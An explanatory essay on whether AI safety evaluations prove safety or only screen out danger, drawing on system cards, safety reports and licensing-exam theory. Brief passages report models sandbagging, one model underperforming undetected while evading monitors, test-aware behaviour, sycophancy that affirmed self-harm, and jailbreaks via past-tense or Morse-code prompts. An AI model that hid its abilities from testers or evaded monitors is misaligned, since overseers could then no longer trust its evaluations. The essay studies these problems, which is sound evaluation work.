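# AI Safety Evaluations as Minimum Screens or as Proofs of Safety

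## What safety evaluations test and which decisions rest on them

A safety evaluation is a test used to judge whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Companies that develop large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, test new models before release, and often during training and after release as well. METR, a research organisation that also tests models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they most often name three dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly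 on such tests.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports an average score of 0.221 for human experts on this test and a score of 0.58 for Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

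A model that knows virology won't necessarily misuse it, so developers also run alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people or breaks rules when it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran its new model through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent. The model seriously misbehaved about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

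The remaining tests concern safeguards, which are meant to prevent harmful uses of a model's abilities. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen the requests and the answers. To test the model's own refusals, OpenAI ran automated attackers against Astra with the classifiers switched off. The attackers could talk to the model over several turns, study its replies and change tactics. When they were allowed *n* attempts, OpenAI counted the defence as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of them. This rule is strict, because a model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

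The version of a model that testers use greatly affects the results. If the model refuses to answer, a test can underestimate its ability. Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training that produces refusals. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and METR found commitments to it in seven of the twelve policies.

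### Four common formats

Question sets are the cheapest format to run. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish closed-ended tasks, where the model picks from given answers, from open-ended ones, where it has to produce something new. The virology test is closed-ended, so a computer can grade every model the same way. Interpreting the score requires a reference point, which Carro and colleagues call a baseline. A score of 0.58 out of 1, for example, is more than twice the experts' average of 0.221.

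Agent tasks resemble real work more closely. The model gets tools, a time limit and a goal, and has to decide how to reach it. Anthropic ran one such task with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each scored for an unnamed property. It has to work out how sequence relates to score, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones that score as high as possible. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing time with a graphics processor and made eight separate attempts. Dyno had earlier given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The model's predictions beat the 90th percentile of that group.

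In red teaming, experts act as adversaries. They may attack a model's safeguards, or they may work on a harmful plan with a model that has no safeguards and judge how much it helps. Anthropic's specialists in biological and chemical defence took the second approach. They rated the model's "uplift", the help it gave beyond what people could get elsewhere, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third rated it 0. Such human judgement catches things that a set of questions misses, but with so few raters, one dissenter changes the overall result.

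Trials with human participants measure what people achieve with a model's help. Anthropic and the firm Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with experts in using language models, and the biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. However, all the teams had the model, so there is only indirect evidence that it made the difference, namely that seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it.

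### From a score to a release

Anthropic counts a result on the virology test as notable once a model reaches the expert average, and Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 is well above it. The model also passed Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two longer agent tasks about planning the acquisition of a dangerous virus, scoring 0.81 and 0.87. It did less well on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. There it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, which is below the lower of two levels of concern. Anthropic has doubts about that test and plans to drop it, because a design can pass the automatic grading and still yield no working virus.

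The developer then had to compare these scores with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain such thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a planned release. Bengio and colleagues call this approach an "if-then commitment", in which the developer takes certain measures if a model turns out to have a certain ability. The threshold in this case, which Anthropic calls CB-1, is the point at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

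That definition concerns what people could do in the world with the model's help and includes no test score, so somebody has to judge whether 0.58 on one test and 0.87 on another meet it. Anthropic judged that the model may have crossed the line, admitted that it was hard to be fully confident, and treated the model as having crossed it. This outcome is a flag, meaning that the testers found the dangerous ability at the level that counts.

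Anthropic released the model despite a flag, in two forms that share the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has classifiers that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. With these and other protections in place, including rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons to be low but "still not negligible".

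All of this appears in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, test results and known limitations. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

The same card also contains the opposite kind of result, a clean one, meaning that the testers did not find the ability at the level that counts. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare specialists whom such a project would otherwise have to recruit. The scores alone did not settle the question, because the model passed the level that Anthropic regards as notable on both relevant automated tests, one of them the RNA task. The deciding evidence came from people who had worked with the model. They reported few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, occasional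 misreadings of the scientific literature and plans that ignored practical limits. Anthropic held the conclusion "with some uncertainty" and added extra biology safeguards anyway. Three months earlier, it had called the same determination for the preceding model "a much less clear judgment" than for the models before it.

OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It had rated earlier models one level lower, at "high". OpenAI explained in a later update that a model counts as critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In the system card, dated 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra met this threshold. It released the model that day, with stronger protections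 against misuse and with monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself.

### Who runs the tests

Developers mostly run their own safety evaluations. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and decided what the results meant. Outside organisations also contributed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped to build the virology questions, and Dyno graded the RNA task by the rubric it uses for human candidates. METR examined the model's ability to automate AI research and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's own. It did similar work on the next model, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in a separate section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of that model's system card. OpenAI worked with the security company Gray Swan to test whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack the model.

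Governments have also set up institutes that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Lawmakers have mostly left testing to developers and asked them to be open about it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers. Independent testers often have less access than the developer's own staff. Bengio and colleagues write that much of what developers know about their models, including internal test results, never becomes public.

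### From "not found" to "safe enough"

Much of the good news in a system card is that testers looked for a problem and did not find it. Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). It also monitored the model in internal use and found no overtly malicious actions.

Public announcements tend to go further. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a model that it had "made safe for general use". In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company says it can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because its safeguards are strong. Confidence in safeguards comes largely from attackers' failed attempts to get past them, so a conclusion about safety rests indirectly on nobody having found a way through. In the research literature, Carro and colleagues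 list both identifying risks and assuring safety among the possible objectives of an evaluation, although a test can do the first well and the second badly.

People can treat a good evaluation result as a minimum screen, which removes only one reason against release, or as sufficient proof that the model is safe enough. Developers sometimes draw this distinction themselves. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI amended the system card to warn that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about red teaming, in which testers often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources.

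How much it matters whether evaluations are read as minimum screens or as proofs of safety depends on how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues find that they predict it poorly, a shortfall they call the "evaluation gap" and trace to three limitations.

Many tests do not measure what they are meant to. A model can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by using a shortcut, which inflates its score. Some dangerous abilities are hard to test directly because testing them would involve doing part of the dangerous activity. Models can also do worse on a test than they would elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

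An accurate score may still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

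The third limitation is that nobody can list in advance every way people will use a model or every way it will fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense, a trick that is obvious only in hindsight.

Tests can make a model look more or less capable than it is in real use. Bengio and colleagues observe that test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real work is messier than a test. They also warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release, now that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

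A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to a safety case in its treatment of misaligned models, with eight numbered claims, an argument that connects them and a list of limitations.

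## What a floor claims and what a certificate claims

Each way of reading a safety evaluation is a conditional that ties one possible result to one conclusion:

- Floor: if the evaluation flags the model, do not deploy it without further safeguards.
- Certificate of adequacy: if the evaluation comes out clean, the model is safe enough to deploy.

Neither claim follows from the other, because the floor claim is only about flagged results and the certificate claim is only about clean ones. A developer can accept the floor claim without the certificate claim. A flag in biology would then stop the release, but after a clean biology result the developer would still have to check cyberattacks, deception and everything else.

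A developer can also coherently treat a test as a certificate but not a floor. Suppose it gives every new model a short set of virology questions and takes a very low score as proof that the model can't help with a weapon. A high score only sends the model on to more thorough tests, since many models might know virology and still be useless in a laboratory. A developer who accepts both claims lets the test alone decide every release.

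A floor is a rule about what to do when an evaluation flags a model. The rule can be sensible even if half the flags are mistaken, provided the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent. A certificate is a claim about the model itself, and it holds only if the risk that remains after a clean result is small enough to accept.

### Three meanings of "floor"

In the floor reading, "floor" means a minimum requirement, like the lowest passing mark on a licensing exam. Researchers also use the word for a measured lower bound on what a model can do, as Mahran (2026) does in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. When the ability is dangerous, a score that raises this lower bound can also make the model fail the minimum requirement. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1's high score on planning how to acquire a virus put it on the wrong side of Anthropic's threshold, which was the minimum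 requirement.

Such a bound is only a lower one because a system can have a capability without showing it. Carro and colleagues call having the capability competence and showing it performance. On the philosophical account they cite, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A successful performance therefore reveals competence, but a failed one doesn't show that competence is missing.

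"Floor" can also mean worst-case reliability, which is how badly a system behaves at its worst. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 has an excellent average but a poor floor. Testers observe only the worst behaviour they find, never the true worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of open problems, therefore treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and concludes that most evaluations underestimate the worst case. It gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become. The model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

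### Who sets the minimum

A minimum requirement presupposes that someone has decided what the minimum is. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, that AI policy tends to skip this step. They use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard: an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. Other industries first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it, whereas in AI, evaluations take the place of a standard that nobody has agreed on.

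Abdu and Jacobs object that this gives evaluations more authority than they deserve. The companies that sell the models also design many of the tests, and there is so little agreement about which test suits which purpose that a company can pick the ones that make it look good. They don't think making evaluations more like standards would fix this, because it would give the tests even more authority while hiding the political choices in them, such as whose safety matters and which harms count. They want policymakers to see that meaningful standards come first, and that experts in the relevant harms and the people affected should have a say in them.

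Abdu and Jacobs's evidence is how companies and agencies talk about evaluations, so they give no reason to think that any particular test is inaccurate. They also read Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rather ungenerously. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that the testing of AI is far less developed than that of aeroplanes and cars, and asked for funding for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs see this as an argument for delaying regulation. It may have served as one, but his description of the science was accurate.

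Their criticism does apply to flags, because somebody has to choose the threshold. Anthropic both set CB-1, its weapons threshold, and judged whether its models had reached it. Such a floor still commits the company to something, even if nobody else agreed to it. The criticism applies more strongly to a certificate, because "safe enough" depends on how much risk other people should have to bear, and a developer can't settle that by measuring its model.

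### The lower-bound argument

The best-known argument against certificates comes from two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests show what a model can do at least and never what it can do at most. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

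1. If a model completes a task in a test, it can do that task.
2. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring the ability out.
3. Testers have no principled way to tell which of the two happened.
4. So a success sets a lower bound on the model's ability, and a failure sets no upper bound.

Barnett and Thiergart call the evidence from a success conclusive. This is true of the task itself but less clearly true of the ability behind it. Bengio and colleagues point out that many models may have trained on the questions used to test them, so a high score can reflect memorised answers. A table listing the correct answer to every question would get full marks and could do nothing else. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model which answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but that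 real attacks aren't drawn from that set. A working attack on real software is therefore strong evidence of danger, and a multiple-choice score is much weaker evidence.

A model's failure on a test can be the testers' fault. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. A Google team then built better scaffolding, the tools and instructions that surround a model, for its Naptime project. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A model might also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so even one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task could be able to complete the whole task. The gap between what tests measure and what a model can do may shrink as developers train models to work as agents and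 the models rely less on scaffolding, although Barnett and Thiergart consider this very uncertain.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that testers can't tell the two kinds of failure apart, but Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. To judge misuse, testers need to know only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. If testers are better than any attacker at drawing out a dangerous ability, their failure is good evidence that attackers will fail too. Testers can gain this advantage by working with a version that has no safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. They lose it if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. They may never have had an advantage over a hostile government, because its abilities are secret.

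That kind of comparison doesn't help with a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester has discovered or deliberately do badly on the test. Testers sometimes set up honeypots, which are situations where a model could apparently cause harm without anyone noticing. A model that attempts the harm has shown that it is misaligned, but one that doesn't may be well behaved or may have recognised the trap.

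Mahran has since given the argument a mathematical form. The theory describes any agent, whether model or examiner, by which inputs it can tell apart. Suppose an examiner can distinguish two viruses but not two strains of the same virus. A model that can't distinguish the viruses has to give the same answer for both, which the examiner will notice. A model that can distinguish even the strains can answer as though it couldn't, and the examiner can't tell from its replies. Testing can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but it can't show that the model fails to draw one unless the model cooperates. Pushing the model harder doesn't change this, though an examiner who can make finer distinctions sometimes can.

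This result concerns what is possible. It assumes that the model knows how the examiner perceives things, and it is about telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. How often real models hide their abilities is an empirical question. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. Even though this happened under pressure from testers, it means a safety argument can no longer assume that the model will cooperate.

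Statistical work, by contrast, suggests that evaluations can sometimes support an upper bound on how often a model succeeds at a task. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks an ability as a hypothesis to test. They calculate when a given number of successes in a given number of independent trials justifies concluding that the true success rate is below a chosen threshold. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion about harms that would be common if they occurred at all, where a clean result on a few hundred prompts can be strong evidence.

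These bounds hold only for the procedure the testers used. More trials of GPT-4 Turbo in the original set-up would have measured the 5% more precisely without bringing the estimate closer to 71%. Many evaluations don't establish even this limited upper bound. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited reports that models lack certain abilities rest on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

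Tests can establish an upper bound on how often a model does something under a given procedure and, if the testers are good enough, on what weaker attackers could get from it. They can't establish one for what anyone might ever get from the model, or for what it might do by itself.

Expert opinion has moved close to this position. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, met in Singapore in April 2025. A committee including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio drafted the resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which calls current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The *Singapore Consensus* cites a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that people discovered only after release. The July 2026 edition keeps the quoted sentence. Neither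 edition reports a new experiment, so the statement carries weight mainly because people who build and test the models agreed to it. It is also milder than Barnett and Thiergart's view that no amount of extra effort will fix the problem while tests examine only behaviour, since "not yet" allows that better tests could.

### How much each result shows

A test result can be useful evidence without being proof. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. If the test wrongly flags 10% of the 900 safe models, it produces 90 false flags. How much a pass or a flag should change the 10% estimate then depends on how many of the dangerous models the test catches.

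| Dangerous models caught | Flagged: dangerous / safe | Clean: dangerous / safe | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 / 90 | 20 / 810 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 30 / 90 | 70 / 810 | 25% | 8% |

With the better test, a clean result cuts the chance of danger to about a quarter of what it was, so it would be wrong to dismiss such results altogether. With the worse test, the chance only falls from 10% to 8%, and the developer learns almost nothing. Put in these terms, Barnett and Thiergart's complaint is that nobody knows which row of the table describes a real evaluation.

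Flags aren't conclusive either. Slightly more than half of the models that even the better test flags are safe, because it flags 10% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, and safe models are far more common. A developer can therefore reasonably object that a flag may be false.

Whether to act on a flag also depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. After a flag from the worse test, there are three safe models for every dangerous one. Restricting them all is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than three times the damage of needlessly restricting a safe one. After a clean result from the better test, there are about 40 safe models for every dangerous one, so release makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model does less than 40 times the damage of restricting a safe one. For an engineered pandemic, that ratio is surely far higher. At a ratio of 1,000, the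 test would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous models before a clean result alone could justify release. A flag from a mediocre test can therefore justify restricting a model even when a clean result from a much better test would not justify releasing it.

A test that misses most dangerous models is still a poor certificate, because passing it only lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 8%. It is also a poor floor, because 70 of the 100 dangerous models pass. Calling such a test "only a minimum screen" limits what people may conclude from a pass, but it doesn't make the test better at screening.

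### Hard cases

Some flagged models may be safe to release. Astra was flagged for cyberattacks but released with stronger protections. Two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three models in that family as highly capable both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and released them with safeguards fitted to each. If those safeguards work, a model can be safe without a clean result on dangerous abilities. A floor that forbade releasing any flagged model would then be wrong, which is why the definition includes the words "without further safeguards".

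The same words could make the rule meaningless, because if any safeguard counted, a developer could add a superficial filter and proceed. The safeguards therefore need their own floor, with a successful attack flagging them as inadequate. Such attacks are easy to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 deployed AI systems. If anyone can download a model's weights, there may be no adequate safeguard, because users can remove whatever the developer built in. In that case, the floor amounts to a ban on release.

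A certificate is easiest to justify for a narrow product. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' emails, and the surrounding program accepts only five labels as output. No email can make this product print instructions for growing a pathogen. The worst it can do is misfile a message, which matters little and would show up in a trial on the company's own mail. A clean result may well be sufficient to certify the product. But the program is what limits the harm, and the test only had to establish how often the sorting goes wrong. The certificate therefore doesn't extend to the same model behind an open chat window. If the model had been flagged for biology, the restriction to five labels would itself be the further safeguard that the floor requires.

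A test that every model passes satisfies the floor trivially, because it never produces a flag and so nobody can break the rule about flags. If the same test were read as a certificate, every model would count as safe. Either all the models are safe or the test can't detect the danger, and we can't tell which from the results alone. In the example of the 1,000 models, a test that flags nothing leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%.

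Kaur argues more generally that a test's value as evidence depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models. If an attack has a 90% chance of drawing harmful output from an unsafe model and a 10% chance with a safe one, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the chance is 90% for both, a failed attempt provides no evidence about whether the model is safe, even though a 90% success rate may look impressive in a report.

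A test can also flag every new model. Even Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, received a "high" rating in biology and chemistry. These flags may all be correct, in which case the floor rightly requires safeguards for every model. But the ability test no longer distinguishes one release from another, so the decision depends on how well the safeguards work.

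## How licensing exams justify a minimum standard

American states license lawyers, doctors and psychologists, and most candidates have to pass an exam. The people who build these exams have argued for decades about what the public can conclude from a pass. Most of them argue that a pass shows the candidate has reached a minimum level of competence but doesn't guarantee good work afterwards.

Michael Kane, who developed much of the theory behind this answer, directed research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners for eight years. The organization writes much of the American bar exam, so Kane had a professional stake in the exam, but the argument applies to any licensing test.

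### Three ways to read a bar exam

*The Role of Licensure Tests* (Kane, 2005) considers interpreting the bar exam as a sample of legal practice, a prediction of later practice, or a measure of competencies that practice requires.

The most natural way to assess candidates is to watch them handle a sample of real cases and generalise to the rest of their work. Kane thinks this can work for a narrow licence, such as one to operate a particular kind of equipment, because a few observations cover most of the job. Lawyers' work varies far more, and experts may disagree about the best way to handle a case. A supervisor who works beside a trainee every day also finds it hard to stay impartial. Trainees rarely get cases in which a mistake would ruin the client, so the sample leaves out the situations that matter most for protecting the public.

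People also perform unevenly on tasks that look alike, which testing experts call task specificity. The US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to grade medical students at the bedside. When two observers each rated the same student in a different situation, their ratings agreed no more than they would by chance. An examiner would need a great many such ratings to learn much about the student.

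These objections are about cost and consistency, so a good enough supervised practice programme could overcome them. *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* (2024) draws on a State Bar of California programme for what it calls the first empirical evidence that supervised practice is a valid, feasible and fair route to a licence.

Kane rejects reading bar exam scores as predictions of later performance because nobody has a good measure of how well a lawyer serves clients. Employers often read test scores this way, but they can check the predictions against how much a new employee later produces. For lawyers, income and awards are easy to count but measure other things, and a rating scale that covers every kind of legal work has to be so general that it becomes subjective. A lawyer's health, opportunities and personal life also affect the work, and they change in ways that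 no exam could predict.

Kane defends the standard interpretation of professional licences. Practitioners and law teachers identify critical competencies, which are knowledge and skills that a lawyer can't seriously lack and still practise effectively. Examiners then write tasks that require them. A one-minute question might describe a moment in a trial that could last for weeks. The prosecutor has just asked a witness something, and the candidate chooses from four ways for the defence lawyer to respond. Examiners leave out routine work such as scheduling and concentrate on mistakes with serious consequences. Kane quotes an earlier writer, Rakel, who gives the most weight to problems that are "uncommon but harmful if missed".

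Kane describes knowledge of contract law, for example, as "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective practice. A gifted negotiator who doesn't know contract law may win terms that no court will uphold. But a lawyer who knows it well enough to spot an unenforceable clause may still negotiate so badly that the client overpays. Kane takes the same view of the other competencies on the exam. Passing it therefore protects clients from lawyers who lack those competencies, but not from other dangers such as poor negotiating.

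A failing mark supports a stronger conclusion, though it takes two inferences. The examiner infers from the low score that the candidate lacks the competencies, and from this that the candidate would probably practise badly. Kane concedes that either inference can be wrong. If each holds nine times out of ten, the examiner can count on the conclusion for only about 81% of the candidates who fail.

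Kane also requires that examiners can assess a critical competency fairly and consistently, which is harder to defend. *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) argues that candidates memorise hundreds of rules they will never use, and that people who can't interview a client or negotiate with an adversary still get a licence. Kane could accept the point about negotiation, since a pass doesn't promise that skill, but Kane and the paper disagree about whether the omission matters. If clients suffer badly when their lawyer can't negotiate, then negotiation is critical, examiners leave it out only because it is hard to grade, and the minimum is lower than clients need. Kane answers that law schools can assess skills that don't fit into a two-day exam, but also admits that schools may not apply their requirements consistently, which is one reason for having an exam.

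### From an exam script to a licence

A validity argument makes the case that a test score supports a particular conclusion and a particular use. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, follow Kane in dividing it into four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and use. The bar exam that Kane (2009) describes illustrates how these inferences work together. It has 200 multiple-choice questions in six areas of law and typically six to ten written tasks.

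Scoring turns answers into marks. For the multiple-choice questions, experts check that one option is clearly best. For the essays, examiners write the marking rules in advance and train graders until they mark consistently. The scoring inference would fail if, for example, graders gave extra marks for neat handwriting.

Generalization extends the result from the questions on the exam to all the similar ones that examiners could have asked. The usual measure of it is reliability, which is 1 if two versions of the exam would agree perfectly about the candidates and 0 if they would not agree at all. Kane estimates it at about 0.9 for the multiple-choice part, 0.7 for the written part and a little over 0.9 for the two together. The typical error in a candidate's score is the standard deviation of all candidates' scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability), which is 0.32 standard deviations at a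 reliability of 0.9 and 0.55 at 0.7. If errors follow a bell curve, a candidate whose true level is 0.32 standard deviations above the passing score would fail the multiple-choice part about 16% of the time and the written part about 28% of the time.

Extrapolation is the step from exam questions to real legal work. High reliability doesn't support this step, because a measure can be consistent and still wrong, like the stopped watch in Kane's example. The evidence is mostly expert judgement that the questions cover what new lawyers need to know. *A Case for Valid and Nondiscriminatory Bar Exams* (2020) finds that bar examiners have improved their questions and made scores more reliable, but have been less successful at matching the exam to the minimal competence the profession now requires. Medicine has the same problem. Margolis and colleagues note that a doctor who picks the right treatment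 on a multiple-choice test may not do the same with a patient.

The last inference is from the score to the decision to grant or refuse a licence. This requires a passing score, and setting it means judging how good is good enough and balancing the risk of passing unqualified candidates against the risk of failing qualified ones. It also requires a rule for combining marks from different parts of the exam. Kane recommends adding them up and comparing the total with a single passing score.

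That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the claim that each competency is necessary. If an exam has six equal areas and a passing score of 65%, a candidate who knows no contract law and guesses among four options gets about 25% in that area, and still passes with 73% in each of the other five. The state would then license someone whose ignorance of contracts, on Kane's own account, puts clients at risk. Kane accepts a single total because requiring a separate pass in each area fails too many competent people. If each of six separate tests wrongly failed 5% of competent candidates, and the errors were independent, about 26% of them would fail at least one. A single total therefore sets a minimum for legal knowledge as a whole but allows serious gaps in individual areas.

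### The candidates nobody observes

Margolis and colleagues say the gold standard of evidence for extrapolation would be that people who pass practise competently and people who fail do not. They say licensing makes this evidence impossible to obtain, because people who fail are not licensed to practise.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 candidates pass a bar exam, and that 40 of those who pass (5%) later harm a client through ignorance. If half of the 200 who failed would have done the same, the exam kept out 100 dangerous lawyers. If only 5% of them would have, it kept out ten, as many as rejecting 200 candidates at random would have. The records would be identical in both cases, because the candidates who failed never practiced.

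Kane's reading has the same problem. Kane predicts that candidates who fail would probably practise inadequately, without making any prediction about individual candidates who pass. A minimum standard depends on this prediction about those who fail, but nobody can check it by tracking them, because they aren't licensed to practise.

In a 2009 column for The Bar Examiner, Susan Case, the director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, gave four reasons why it is unreasonable to expect the bar exam to predict success. Nobody has a measure of competence that is fair, objective and relevant to every kind of lawyer. Researchers can't evaluate candidates who fail, because they don't practise. Poor results would be hard to interpret, because they might mean that the passing score is too low rather than that the questions are bad. And lawyers who know the law can still perform badly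 because they are disorganised, dishonest or addicted to drugs or alcohol, and these problems sometimes begin after the exam.

The absence of failing candidates is the most serious of these obstacles, because better measurement wouldn't remove it. The difficulty of interpretation matters less, because if many new lawyers lacked basic knowledge, either the questions or the passing score would be at fault, and either way the exam would be passing people it should fail.

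The case for the bar exam relies on other evidence. Practitioners and academics review the questions, and researchers check that irrelevant factors such as handwriting and time limits don't distort the marks. Scores also correlate in reasonable ways with law school grades and the law school admission test. These correlations do little to justify a minimum standard, because people who do well in one academic test would tend to do well in another even if neither had much to do with serving clients.

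### What happens to people who pass

There is more evidence about doctors, partly because they can take a further, voluntary exam. A licence allows a doctor to practise medicine. Certification is an additional credential in a specialty such as internal medicine, and doctors can usually practise without it. (It is a professional qualification and has nothing to do with reading a test as a certificate of adequacy.) Researchers can therefore compare certified doctors with uncertified ones. Margolis and colleagues review many such studies, including these:

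| Comparison | Type of exam | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certified and uncertified internists | Voluntary certification | Certified internists were five times less likely to face disciplinary action |
| Heart-attack patients of certified and uncertified internists or cardiologists | Voluntary certification | Mortality was 19% lower with certified doctors |
| Internists with exam scores in the top and bottom quarters | Voluntary certification | The odds of diabetes care that followed guidelines were 17% higher in the top quarter |
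| Primary care doctors in Quebec with different exam scores | Licensing and certification | Scores were related to preventive care and disease management over four to seven years |

The difference in disciplinary action is large, but it may have little to do with medical knowledge. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* (2024) classifies 6,655 offences behind disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous US states. Negligence made up 28.7% of them, poor record-keeping 14.9% and crime 9.0%. An exam might identify some of the doctors who would be negligent through ignorance, but it can hardly identify future criminals. Conscientious doctors may also be more likely to take an optional exam and less likely to be disciplined. The uncertified group mixes doctors who failed with doctors who never tried, so it doesn't isolate those below the passing score.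 Lipner, who co-wrote both the chapter and the disciplinary study, works for the board that certifies internists.

A 19% reduction in mortality would mean, for instance, 81 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 100. Some of that difference could come from the hospital, if certified cardiologists tend to work at better ones. Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, point out that doctors who do well in the US licensing exam get better jobs in better institutions, which may affect patients as much as the individual doctor does. The diabetes result is smaller than it may sound, since if half the patients of the lowest scorers received care that followed the guidelines, 17% higher odds would raise the share to 54%.

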